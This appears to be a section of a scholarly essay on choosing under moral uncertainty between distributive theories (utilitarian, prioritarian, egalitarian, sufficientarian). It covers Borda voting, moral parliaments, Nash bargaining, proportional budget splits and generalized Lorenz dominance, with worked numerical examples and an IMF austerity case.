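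Some egalitarian theories become more extreme as the background population grows. Asheim and Zuber proposed multiplying the worst-off person's level by a fraction β, the second worst-off person's by β², and so on. As the background grows, this theory approaches a version of leximin, with all the difficulties of absolute priority. Suppose β is 0.9 and everyone in the background is at 100. Once the background contains at least 86 people, the theory ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. For someone hedging between this theory and utilitarianism, the two theories conflict more sharply as the background grows.

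## What do voting over theories and a moral parliament recommend?

Averaging the theories' scores requires an exchange rate between them, and every way of choosing one has favoured some theories over others. Voting over theories needs no such rate because it uses only each theory's ranking of the options. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of the theories, and each compares options only by their own theory's standards.

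### Voting by rank

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest sum.

If no theory has ties, counting only the options ranked below gives the same final order. In the three-person example, with the sufficientarian threshold at 49, the counts are:

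| Options ranked below | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prioritarian | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficientarian | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | **6** | 3 |

With equal credence in each theory, B therefore wins by 6 to 3 (omitting the common factor of a quarter). Two theories rank it first and none ranks it last.

The Borda rule gives an option credit for ranking second, unlike a rule that counts only first places. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. The theory she finds most probable, at 35 per cent, ranks conviction first, but her other two theories rank it last. All three rank a retrial first or second. Under My Favourite Theory she should convict, while under the Borda rule she should choose the retrial.

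She could instead look for the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Sometimes no option does, and voting theorists have devised several rules for such cases. MacAskill and colleagues reject all of them because a change in credence can have perverse results. In their example, a military commander using one of these rules raises her credence in a theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and the rule then recommends a plan that is worse according to that theory than the one it recommended before. The Borda rule never does this if all the theories merely rank the options.

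### What the ranks leave out

MacAskill and colleagues also appeal to a condition called cancellation. If credence is equally divided over which option is better in every pair, all the options should come out equally good. Among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda rule meets this condition.

Our example shows what the condition implies. The utilitarian and the egalitarian rank the options in opposite orders, A, B, C and C, B, A, so at equal credences the Borda rule is indifferent between all three. Averaging the two theories' unadjusted scores favoured B, which is fairly good on both, but the ranks do not show how good B is on either theory.

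Someone might still prefer B on the ranks alone because it avoids the worst result on either theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is a form of risk aversion, which they do not build into MEC either. But if the theories measure how far apart the options are, they think it is a mistake to ignore that information. They therefore use the Borda rule only for theories that merely rank options. For the others they use MEC, rescaling the scores to equal variance if the theories have no common unit.

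All four theories in our example imply how much better one option is than another, as well as how the options rank. Suppose we raise the first person in A from 100 to 120. The utilitarian preference for A over B grows from 19 to 39, and the prioritarian preference for B falls from 1 to 0.05. No ranking changes, so B still wins by 6 to 3. With only two options, the Borda rule picks the one favoured by theories with more total credence, however much is at stake for the other theories.

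However, the Borda rule can include leximin without letting it dominate the choice. Leximin ranks B first, C second and A last. If someone divides their credence between leximin and utilitarianism, the rule selects B only if their credence in leximin is above one third. When we represented leximin by a very steep prioritarian theory, a credence of about 1 in 80 million could be enough to select B. Voting also removes the need to decide how steep that theory should be.

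### Near-copies of an option

The one-third threshold depends on C being available. With only A and B to choose from, leximin would need more than half the credence.

Options that nobody would choose can also decide the result. Suppose the credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism, 0.1 in prioritarianism, 0.2 in egalitarianism and 0.1 in sufficientarianism. A wins by 1.3 to 1.2. Now add two slightly worse copies of C, one with everyone at 35.5 and one with everyone at 35.

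| Credence-weighted score | A | B | C | Everyone at 35.5 | Everyone at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copies | **1.3** | 1.2 | 0.5 | | |
| With the copies | 2.7 | **2.8** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

B now wins, although every theory ranks both copies below C. The sufficientarian theory places C and its copies between B and A, so it now ranks B four places above A instead of two, while the other theories still rank A and B one place apart. On the sufficientarian theory, B is still better than A by 32 units of shortfall.

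In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) calls the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to minor variants of an option and to options that are worse than another for everyone. The copies of C fall into both categories. Nehring still compares each option with the alternatives, but weights the alternatives unequally, depending on the rankings.

MacAskill and colleagues propose a similar fix, a measure that gives each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If A and B have a size of 1/3 each, and C and its two copies split the remaining 1/3 equally, A wins by 0.2 to 0.13, exactly as it did without the copies.

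This works well if someone has described one option in several ways, such as flicking a switch left or right, but it is harder to apply to options that really differ. A distribution with everyone at 35 is plainly a near-copy of one with everyone at 36, but it is unclear whether one with everyone at 25 should share C's size or have its own. This matters because B wins whenever C and its copies together make up more than half of the total size, as they do if all five options are equally large.

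Tarsney doubts that anyone can define a measure in a principled and general way without reaching wildly implausible practical conclusions. He also thinks the sensitivity to other options makes sense only if ranks are an imperfect guide to strengths of preference that we cannot observe. If a theory ranks many options between B and A, that may be evidence that it strongly prefers B. But a theory that only ranks options has no strengths of preference to discover.

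Tarsney also objects more generally that assigning numbers to a bare ranking makes up information, because infinitely many sets of numbers fit the same ranking and nothing in the theory favours equal steps. He gives this objection little weight, since equal steps are the most natural choice and have some attractive formal properties.

### Combining rankings with numbers

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone unsure between leximin and utilitarianism assign Borda scores to leximin's ranking, rescale them to the same variance as the utilitarian scores, and choose the option with the highest expected score.

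Tarsney shows that this can give a theory great influence because of how it ranks hopeless options. Suppose there are a million options, and ten theories agree on the hundred worth considering. Nine of the theories rank all million in strict order, while the tenth is indifferent between the 999,900 bad ones. After rescaling, a one-place difference between good options counts almost 60 times as much in the tenth theory's ranking as in any of the others. Tarsney says this gives the tenth theory near-dictatorial power even at a credence of 1 per cent. This slightly exaggerates its power, since the other nine could still outvote it if they all agreed, but its extra influence is unjustified.

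Tarsney tentatively prefers to work in stages, first averaging the theories that have comparable numbers and then combining the result with the rest. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case of three options:

| Credence | Type of theory | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | Ranking only | Best | Middle | Worst |
| 2/9 | Numerical | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3/9 | Numerical | 0 | 10 | 20 |

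The two numerical theories give the options average scores of 8, 10 and 12, so their combined credence of 5/9 goes to the third option, which wins. If the person then gives up the theory in the middle row, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and the first option wins. The first option therefore wins because the person has lost all credence in a theory that ranks it best. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by combining all the theories in one step. However, they report an example of Tarsney's in which one-step methods can go wrong in the same way if the person is also uncertain about the facts.

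### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord and described it informally in 2009. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller account. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and you do what the parliament decides.

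If the option with the most votes always won, a theory with more than half the delegates would have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 20 per cent of the votes has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so even a small minority has something to bargain with. To avoid leaving a serious decision to luck, they add that the delegates should negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes should then win. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they believe the lottery will take place.

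With the earlier credences of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a parliament of 100 has 60 utilitarians, 10 prioritarians, 20 egalitarians and 10 sufficientarians. If each member votes for their favourite option, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and B and C have 20 per cent each.

The utilitarians dislike the chance of C, where the total is 41 lower than in B. The egalitarians dislike the chance of A, which they score 117 lower than B. The two groups can therefore make a deal in which the egalitarians vote for B instead of C and some of the utilitarians vote for B instead of A. Both groups expect a better result by their own standards if from 3 to 43 utilitarians switch.

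What you should do depends on the terms of the deal. A has the most votes if fewer than 10 utilitarians switch, and B does if more than 10 switch. Newberry and Ord do not describe the negotiations in enough detail to determine which will happen.

They do argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and a third scores 4 on both. MEC never recommends the third option, whatever the credences or the exchange rate, because one of the extremes always has a higher weighted average. A parliament could choose it. But a coin toss between the two extremes has an expected score of 5 on each theory, so if both theories value gambles by their expected scores, the toss is better than the compromise on both. The argument is more convincing where tossing a coin is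 unacceptable.

Newberry and Ord also point to a serious weakness that a parliament shares with the narrow equal-say rules. If it makes decisions separately, its choices can go in a circle, as with the earlier options X, Y and Z, or add up to a series that is worse than another series according to every theory. A parliament could avoid this by settling a whole lifetime of decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord think some such drawback is almost unavoidable for any method that keeps small credences from dominating.

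### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiations precise by leaving out the vote and using a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. With two theories, it selects the option with the highest value of

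(gain over the fallback on theory 1)^*c*₁ × (gain over the fallback on theory 2)^*c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the credences, and no theory may end up worse off than at the fallback. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 10 multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the choice stays the same and we need no exchange rate. Dividing a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

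Suppose the utilitarian and prioritarian delegates have equal weight and cannot agree on lotteries. We can then simply multiply the two gains. The result depends on the fallback:

| Fallback | Gains in A | Gains in B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 and 2 | 41 and 3 | 120 | **123** |
| Everyone at zero | 168 and 20 | 149 and 21 | **3,360** | 3,129 |

The fallback does the work that the exchange rate did. In a choice between A and B at equal credences, multiplying the gains gives the same answer as MEC with

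*k* = (utilitarian gains in A and B) / (prioritarian gains in A and B)

This is 101 / 5 = 20.2 if the fallback is C, and 317 / 41, or about 7.7, if the fallback is everyone at zero. As before, B wins if *k* is above 19. A worse fallback favours the utilitarian for the same reason that adding an option with everyone at zero did under the equal-say rules. The winner changes from A to B when the fallback rises from everyone at 34 to everyone at 35.

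When people bargain, the fallback is usually a fact about what will happen if talks fail. Theories cannot walk away from a negotiation, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think we should just pick the fallback that makes the method work best. They mention several candidates:

- Each theory's worst available score. In our example this gives the same scores as C, but adding an option with everyone at zero moves it there and changes the choice from B to A.
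- The worst scores among the options that no other option beats on every theory. Only A and B then count. Each theory gains nothing from the other's favourite, so both products are zero.
- A lottery that selects each theory's favourite with a probability equal to its credence. Here that is a coin toss between A and B, and neither option is better than the toss on both theories.
- Doing nothing, which may be a reasonable choice for a charity but means little for an authority that has to allocate its budget somehow.

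Allowing lotteries changes the answer again. If the fallback is C, the highest product comes from a lottery with a 42 per cent chance of A and a 58 per cent chance of B. Lotteries also require every theory to value gambles by their expected scores. Leximin does not, so it can be included in a Borda vote but not in this kind of bargaining.

Bargaining is also only partly sensitive to the stakes. If A and B are the only options, the fallback is each theory's worst score, and credences are equal, the solution is a coin toss, whether the utilitarian prefers A by 19 units or by 19,000. Stronger preferences affect the outcome only when a theory's representative can trade one decision for another.

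Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who is equally divided between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction. The decision about the money matters much more according to the utilitarian theory, while the reverse is true according to common-sense morality. If Jenny considers the decisions together, bargaining recommends following common-sense morality on the killing and the utilitarian theory on the money, so she lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk. If she considers them separately, bargaining recommends a coin toss for each.

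Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that Jenny should bargain over all the plans she can now decide on. This gives the sensible answer in her case. It also means two committees with the same credences may have to divide benefits differently because one plans further ahead.

In the 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). In the published version (2024), they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

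### Dividing a budget

When the decision is how to spend money, a simpler way to take every theory into account is to divide the money in proportion to one's credence in each. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Many people think the donor should split the money 60 to 40.

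MEC almost never recommends this. Suppose each theory thinks a pound does five times as much good when spent on its own favoured cause as on the other. If the donor gives *h* per cent to health, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4*h*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*

which is highest when everything goes to health. MEC can favour a split if each cause has diminishing returns, but only by coincidence will the shares match the credences.

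Nash bargaining does not guarantee the proportional split either. Suppose the value of spending is the square root of health's share under the health theory, while each pound counts equally under the other theory, and the fallback is each theory's worst score. The solution then gives health only 43 per cent of the money. Health's share is smaller because, under the health theory, each extra pound adds less value than the one before.

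Lloyd instead gives each theory a share of the money in proportion to the credence in it. The theories can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar kind of internal bargaining, and Kaczmarek and colleagues develop the idea into Moral Marketplace Theory. They use Nash's solution to decide which trades occur, with the proportional split as the fallback. This fallback has a rationale that the others lack, because it is what would happen if the theories didn't trade. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has divided its funding between "worldviews" in a broadly similar way.

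The trades matter because proportional spending can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor equally divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Without a trade, half the money would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Protecting children from malaria has some value on both theories, so the owners of the two halves agree to spend everything on bed nets.

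### Compromises that no theory ranks first

Bed nets were neither theory's first choice. Proportional spending without trade never funds such a compromise, even when it is clearly the best option in expectation. Lloyd gives these numbers for two theories with almost equal credence:

| | First theory (51%) | Second theory (49%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| Option 2 | 9 | 9 | **9** |
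| Option 3 | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

If these are causes and value is proportional to spending, dividing the money between options 1 and 3 achieves 0.2 on the first theory and −0.2 on the second. Spending it all on option 2 achieves 9 on both. Jill's choice between the three drugs has the same structure. A simple proportional rule fails in such cases, but trade solves the problem, since both owners would agree to option 2.

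If the options are indivisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. The winner would choose the option, but the ticket holders can make agreements before the draw. In our example, if the utilitarian and the egalitarian have equal credences and make no agreement, A and C are equally likely. That gamble is worth 138 to the utilitarian and 42 to the egalitarian. B is worth more to both, at 149 and 93, so they agree on B. The Borda rule left all three options tied in this case.

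However, trade does not always lead to the compromise. Suppose the credence in utilitarianism is 80 per cent. If both theories value total well-being equally, MEC still recommends B over A, by 137.8 to 129.6, because A is so bad on the egalitarian theory. But without an agreement, the utilitarian now has an 80 per cent chance of getting A. The utilitarian values that prospect at 156 and B at only 149, and so will not accept B. Nash's solution is a lottery with a 57 per cent chance of A.

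Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether acting on such a lottery is acceptable. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win, which here is A. Someone who thinks the two theories share a unit of value therefore has a reason to prefer MEC, though someone who denies that they share one can reply that "best in expectation" has no meaning here.

### When the theories judge the same distribution

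Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the proportional split is most attractive when the causes do not affect each other, as with deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home. Such cases are rare with theories of distribution, because each theory is concerned with everyone's final level of well-being, regardless of who paid for it.

Suppose we have 90 units of resources to divide between two people who both start at well-being 0. Each unit gives the first person 2 units of well-being and the second person 1. A utilitarian would give everything to the first person. A square-root prioritarian would give 60 units to the first and 30 to the second, which puts their well-being at 120 and 30.

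At equal credences, the utilitarian and the prioritarian each control 45 units. The utilitarian gives all 45 to the first person. Knowing this, the prioritarian gives 15 to the first person and 30 to the second, which produces exactly the distribution they wanted, so they have no reason to trade. The outcome is the same for any credence in utilitarianism up to two thirds, even though maximizing a weighted average of the two theories' scores, at any exchange rate, would give more to the first person. Equal shares of the budget can therefore give one theory all the influence, because the prioritarian can use their share to offset the utilitarian's allocation.

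Ownership causes a different problem if a theory ranks every use of its share equally. Simple sufficientarianism does this once everyone has enough, because it gives no value to further benefits. Kaczmarek and colleagues let the person spend such a share as they please. They welcome this for private donors, because it means that a small credence in a very demanding theory does not oblige someone to give away all their spare money. It is harder to accept for a health authority with 30 per cent credence in sufficientarianism, which could then waste 30 per cent of its budget even though the money could do good according to every other theory.

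## Which choices can be settled without comparing the theories?

A decision-maker who has no exchange rate between the theories can still reject an option that every theory they take seriously ranks below another, because the other option has higher expected choiceworthiness at any exchange rate. Welfare economists have a simple test for this kind of agreement, called generalized Lorenz dominance.

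### Comparing running totals

To apply the test, we line people up from the worst off to the best off and add up their well-being one person at a time. One distribution dominates another if its running totals are nowhere lower and at least one is higher. In the three-person example, the running totals are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off person | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Worst-off two | 68 | 85 | 72 |
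| All three | 168 | 149 | 108 |

B dominates C, so we can eliminate C. The choice between A and B remains because neither dominates the other. B is ahead for the worst-off person and in the total for the worst-off two, while A is ahead in the total for all three.

The Pareto principle already favours B over C, but the test can also rank options when one person loses and others gain. Suppose another option leaves the three people at 80, 40 and 28. The first person would be 16 units worse off in B, but B's running totals are higher at every step (36, 85 and 149 against 28, 68 and 148). We could turn the other option into B by moving 8 units from the first person to each of the other two and then giving the second person one more unit. Anyone who accepts the Pigou–Dalton condition and the Pareto principle has to approve of these changes.

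The result does not depend on the unit or the zero of well-being. A larger unit shrinks all the running totals in the same proportion, and a lower zero adds the same amount to both distributions' running totals at each step.

Eliminating C can still affect the choice between A and B if the decision-maker then uses an equal-say rule. For someone equally divided between utilitarianism and square-root prioritarianism, Lockhart's range rule favours B when C is on the list but produces a tie when only A and B are left.

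### Why the test works

The test rests on a theorem about welfare functions that add up an increasing, concave function of each person's well-being. One distribution is at least as good as another on all of these welfare functions exactly when its running totals are nowhere lower. The theorem covers utilitarianism because a straight line counts as concave. *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark 2007) credits the theorem to Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani, who published it in the 1980s, but notes that Tomić had proved it for populations of equal size in 1949.

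We can sketch a proof using shortfalls:

1. Choose any level T. The total shortfall below T is the highest value, over all numbers of people *j*, of *j* × T minus the running total for the worst-off *j* people. This is because including one more person raises the figure if that person is below T and lowers it if they are above.
2. If one distribution's running totals are nowhere lower than another's, its total shortfall is therefore no higher, whatever T is.
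3. Apart from a constant, we can approximate any increasing, concave function as closely as we like by combining shortfalls below different levels, each with a negative weight. A distribution with no higher shortfall at any level therefore scores at least as well on every such function.
4. Conversely, suppose the running total for the worst-off *j* people is lower in the first distribution than in the second. Set T at the level of the *j*th worst-off person in the second. The first distribution then has the larger total shortfall, so at least one theory in the class prefers the second.

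The theories disagree about A and B for the reason given in step 4. A's running total is lower than B's for the worst-off person but higher for all three people together. With a threshold of 36, A has a shortfall of 32 and B has none, but with a threshold of 100, B's shortfall is 151 and A's is 132.

The theorem is harder to apply when the number of people varies. The standard method divides the running totals by the size of the population, so adding a fourth person at level 10 to B counts as a change for the worse, whereas a total utilitarian counts it as an improvement. Trannoy and Weymark develop a version of the test for theories with a critical level, at which adding a person is neutral. We can therefore add enough people at that level to the smaller population to make the numbers equal, and then compare the running totals as before.

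### Which theories agree

The theorem covers utilitarianism and every prioritarian theory. It also covers sufficientarians who minimize total shortfall or give extra weight to deep shortfalls, although they may be indifferent where utilitarians and prioritarians have a preference. *The measurement of welfare change* (Bossert and Dutta 2018) states a wider version that does not require a sum over people. It applies to any impartial welfare function that rises with each person's level and never falls after a Pigou–Dalton transfer.

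This wider version includes moderate egalitarians. For three people and a penalty λ of 0.75, formula E equals half the sum of the three running totals, so raising any of them improves the score. With λ = 3, the value for the strong egalitarian in the example, the formula equals twice the first running total, plus twice the second, minus the third. If the first two are fixed, a higher third total therefore lowers the score, so the strong egalitarian can prefer C to B.

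Leximin also ranks the dominating distribution higher. At the first rank where the running totals differ, everyone below that rank is equally well off in both distributions, so the person at that rank must be better off in the dominating one. This makes dominance especially useful to someone with credence in leximin, because it requires no numerical score for the theory.

Counting the people below a threshold can give a different result from the test. If the threshold is 70, all three people are below it in B, but only two are below it in the option that leaves them at 80, 40 and 28. Someone who minimizes the number of people below 70 therefore rejects B, although B dominates the other option.

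We can settle more choices by making stronger assumptions about priority. If we take square roots before adding, the running totals are 2, 10 and 20 for A and 6, 13 and 21 for B, so B now dominates. Every prioritarian who gives at least as much priority to the worse off as the square-root theory does must favour B, so someone unsure whether γ is ½ or 2 needs no exchange rate between the two theories for this choice. Among the Atkinson functions, only those with γ below about 0.32 rank A above B.

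*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes a similar method for a poverty index that uses the logarithm of income. Unlike the original test, these versions depend on where we set zero, and B no longer dominates if we lower the zero by 100.

### Rankings that hold for every threshold

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem, because people disagree about where to draw the poverty line. In *On the Measurement of Poverty*, Atkinson (1987) recommends checking whether a comparison gives the same result for every line in a plausible range. If it does not, he accepts that there may be no ranking.

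James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks, in *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988), connect this approach to dominance. One distribution has no more total shortfall than another at every possible threshold exactly when its running totals, starting from the worst off, are never lower. For it to have no more people below every threshold, a stricter condition must hold, that the level at each rank is no lower. The condition is weaker for an index that gives extra weight to deep shortfalls.

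B is at least as good as C at every threshold by all three methods. B is at least as good as A only up to a threshold of 49 by headcount, 81 by total shortfall and about 166 by squared shortfalls.

If the threshold can't be above some limit, we only have to compare total shortfalls at thresholds up to that limit. Atkinson proves that the result holds for every measure that adds up a continuous penalty for each person below the threshold, provided the penalty meets two conditions. It must never rise as the person becomes better off, and a unit of improvement must never reduce it more for someone better off. All sufficientarians who use such a measure therefore favour B over A if their thresholds are between 4 and 81. Someone who thinks the threshold is between 30 and 70 can choose B without deciding whether to measure shortfalls in units or as shares of the threshold.

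But agreeing on the threshold is not enough. Suppose everyone accepts a threshold of 49. Two people at 9 and 49 have a total shortfall of 40, while two people at 25 each have a total shortfall of 48. Someone who squares the shortfalls before adding them, however, prefers 25 each, because the sum is 1,152 rather than 1,600. We also have to compare the total shortfalls at every lower level. At a level of 20, for example, the first pair has a shortfall of 11 and the second has none.

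Atkinson applies the method to American incomes, using a range of poverty lines around the official one. At every line he considers, more people were poor in 1982 than in 1979. Whether more people were poor in 1979 than in 1974 depends on whether the line is set above or below the official one. But the total amount by which poor people's incomes fell short of the line was larger in 1979 than in 1974, both at the official line and over a range on either side of it. Someone who rejects headcounts can therefore conclude that poverty rose between those years without choosing a line within that range.

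### Austerity and population health

*Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs between austerity and population health* (Daoud, Herlitz and Subramanian, 2020) compares the four families of theory as guides for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to countries in economic difficulty on condition that they reform their policies, often by cutting public spending. The article reviews nine studies of how these lending programmes affect children. Seven found harm, either directly or in combination with factors such as education and public-sector policy, and the other two found that the programmes reduced infant mortality.

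The article then applies the theories to an invented example with two countries and five people. If we know only each country's total, egalitarians and prioritarians seem to favour one outcome, while those who maximize the total favour the other. Once we know how well off each person is, all three favour the same outcome, as does a sufficientarian with a threshold of 30, so we can choose it without comparing the theories.

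Agreement between the theories does much less to settle the real policy question. Daoud and colleagues argue that supporters of every theory have some reason to care about a minimum threshold. For example, people above it can contribute more to the economy, which raises the total, and bringing people up to it reduces inequality. But they do not rank actual IMF programmes by the four theories, and they recommend sufficientarianism mainly because it fits the IMF's existing mandate, along with its focus on the poorest and the principle of doing no harm.

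Under one proposed amendment, IMF programmes should not push individuals or populations below a threshold of well-being. In the strict version, a programme is unfair if it pushes even one person below the threshold. In a laxer version, only the effect on the population as a whole counts.

The strict version can rule out a policy that all four theories support. Suppose the threshold is 49 and a programme raises one person from 10 to 40 while lowering another from 49 to 48. The running totals rise from 10 and 59 to 40 and 88, the gap shrinks, and the total shortfall falls from 39 to 10. Yet the programme is unfair under the strict version because it pushes the second person below the threshold. One could defend this as a rule against harming people, but such a rule does not follow from the theories' shared reasons for caring about thresholds.

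### How often distributions cross

In practice, many distributions cross. Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014), in *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions*, compared British household incomes in 14 years between 1994 and 2010. The running-total test ranked 45 of the 91 pairs of years, which they call a high rate compared with some other datasets. For example, 2007 dominates every earlier year in the data.

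The rate for well-being could be higher than the rate for income. If income has diminishing marginal utility and affects everyone's well-being in the same way, dominance in income implies dominance in well-being. Two income distributions can also cross when the corresponding well-being distributions do not. A and B, for example, no longer cross once we take square roots.

Aaberge and colleagues tried to rank the remaining 46 pairs with narrower classes of welfare function. Functions that give more weight to differences among the poor ranked hardly any of the pairs, while functions that give more weight to differences among the rich ranked all but one. These extra rankings depend on excluding some views about inequality, so they do not help someone who still takes those views seriously.

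Their second application shows that the ranking of two policies can depend on which views we exclude. A trial in Connecticut assigned some welfare recipients to a programme called Jobs First, which let them keep more of their benefits while working but stopped payments after 21 months. The others stayed on the existing programme. The two groups' income distributions cross. One class of welfare functions ranks the existing programme higher, but even the mildest function in that class gives a person at the 5th percentile about 89 times as much weight as the median person. Another class, whose mildest function gives that person 1.9 times as much weight as the median person, ranks Jobs First higher.

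Theories that differ about more than distribution may not agree on any comparison between options. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) describes a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during a pandemic. The government is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism, a theory that protects the most vulnerable or a libertarian theory. With the scores Van de Poel assigns, there is no pair of options that all three theories rank the same way, so the government cannot eliminate any of the options.

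Van de Poel also objects that MEC does not let officials justify a decision by the moral reasons behind it, because they can offer only a calculation. Choosing an option that every theory prefers avoids this problem, because officials can give their critics reasons from whichever theory those critics accept.

### Agreement on ranking but not on size

The theories can all agree that a change is an improvement but disagree about how large it is. Suppose everyone in one group rises from 90 to 100, and everyone in another group of the same size rises from 0 to 9. The first group gains more well-being at every rank, but a square-root prioritarian values its gain at 0.51 per person and the second group's at 3. Bossert and Dutta prove that larger gains at every rank guarantee agreement about size only among welfare functions that give each rank a fixed weight, as utilitarianism and formula E do.

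This matters when a budget can pay for only one of two improvements. Suppose one programme would move three people from C to B, and another would raise a fourth person from 4 to 36. Utilitarians and square-root prioritarians approve of both, but utilitarians value the first at 41 and the second at 32, while prioritarians value them at 3 and 4. At equal credences, MEC recommends the first programme if *k* is below 9 and the second if it is above 9, so the decision-maker still needs an exchange rate.
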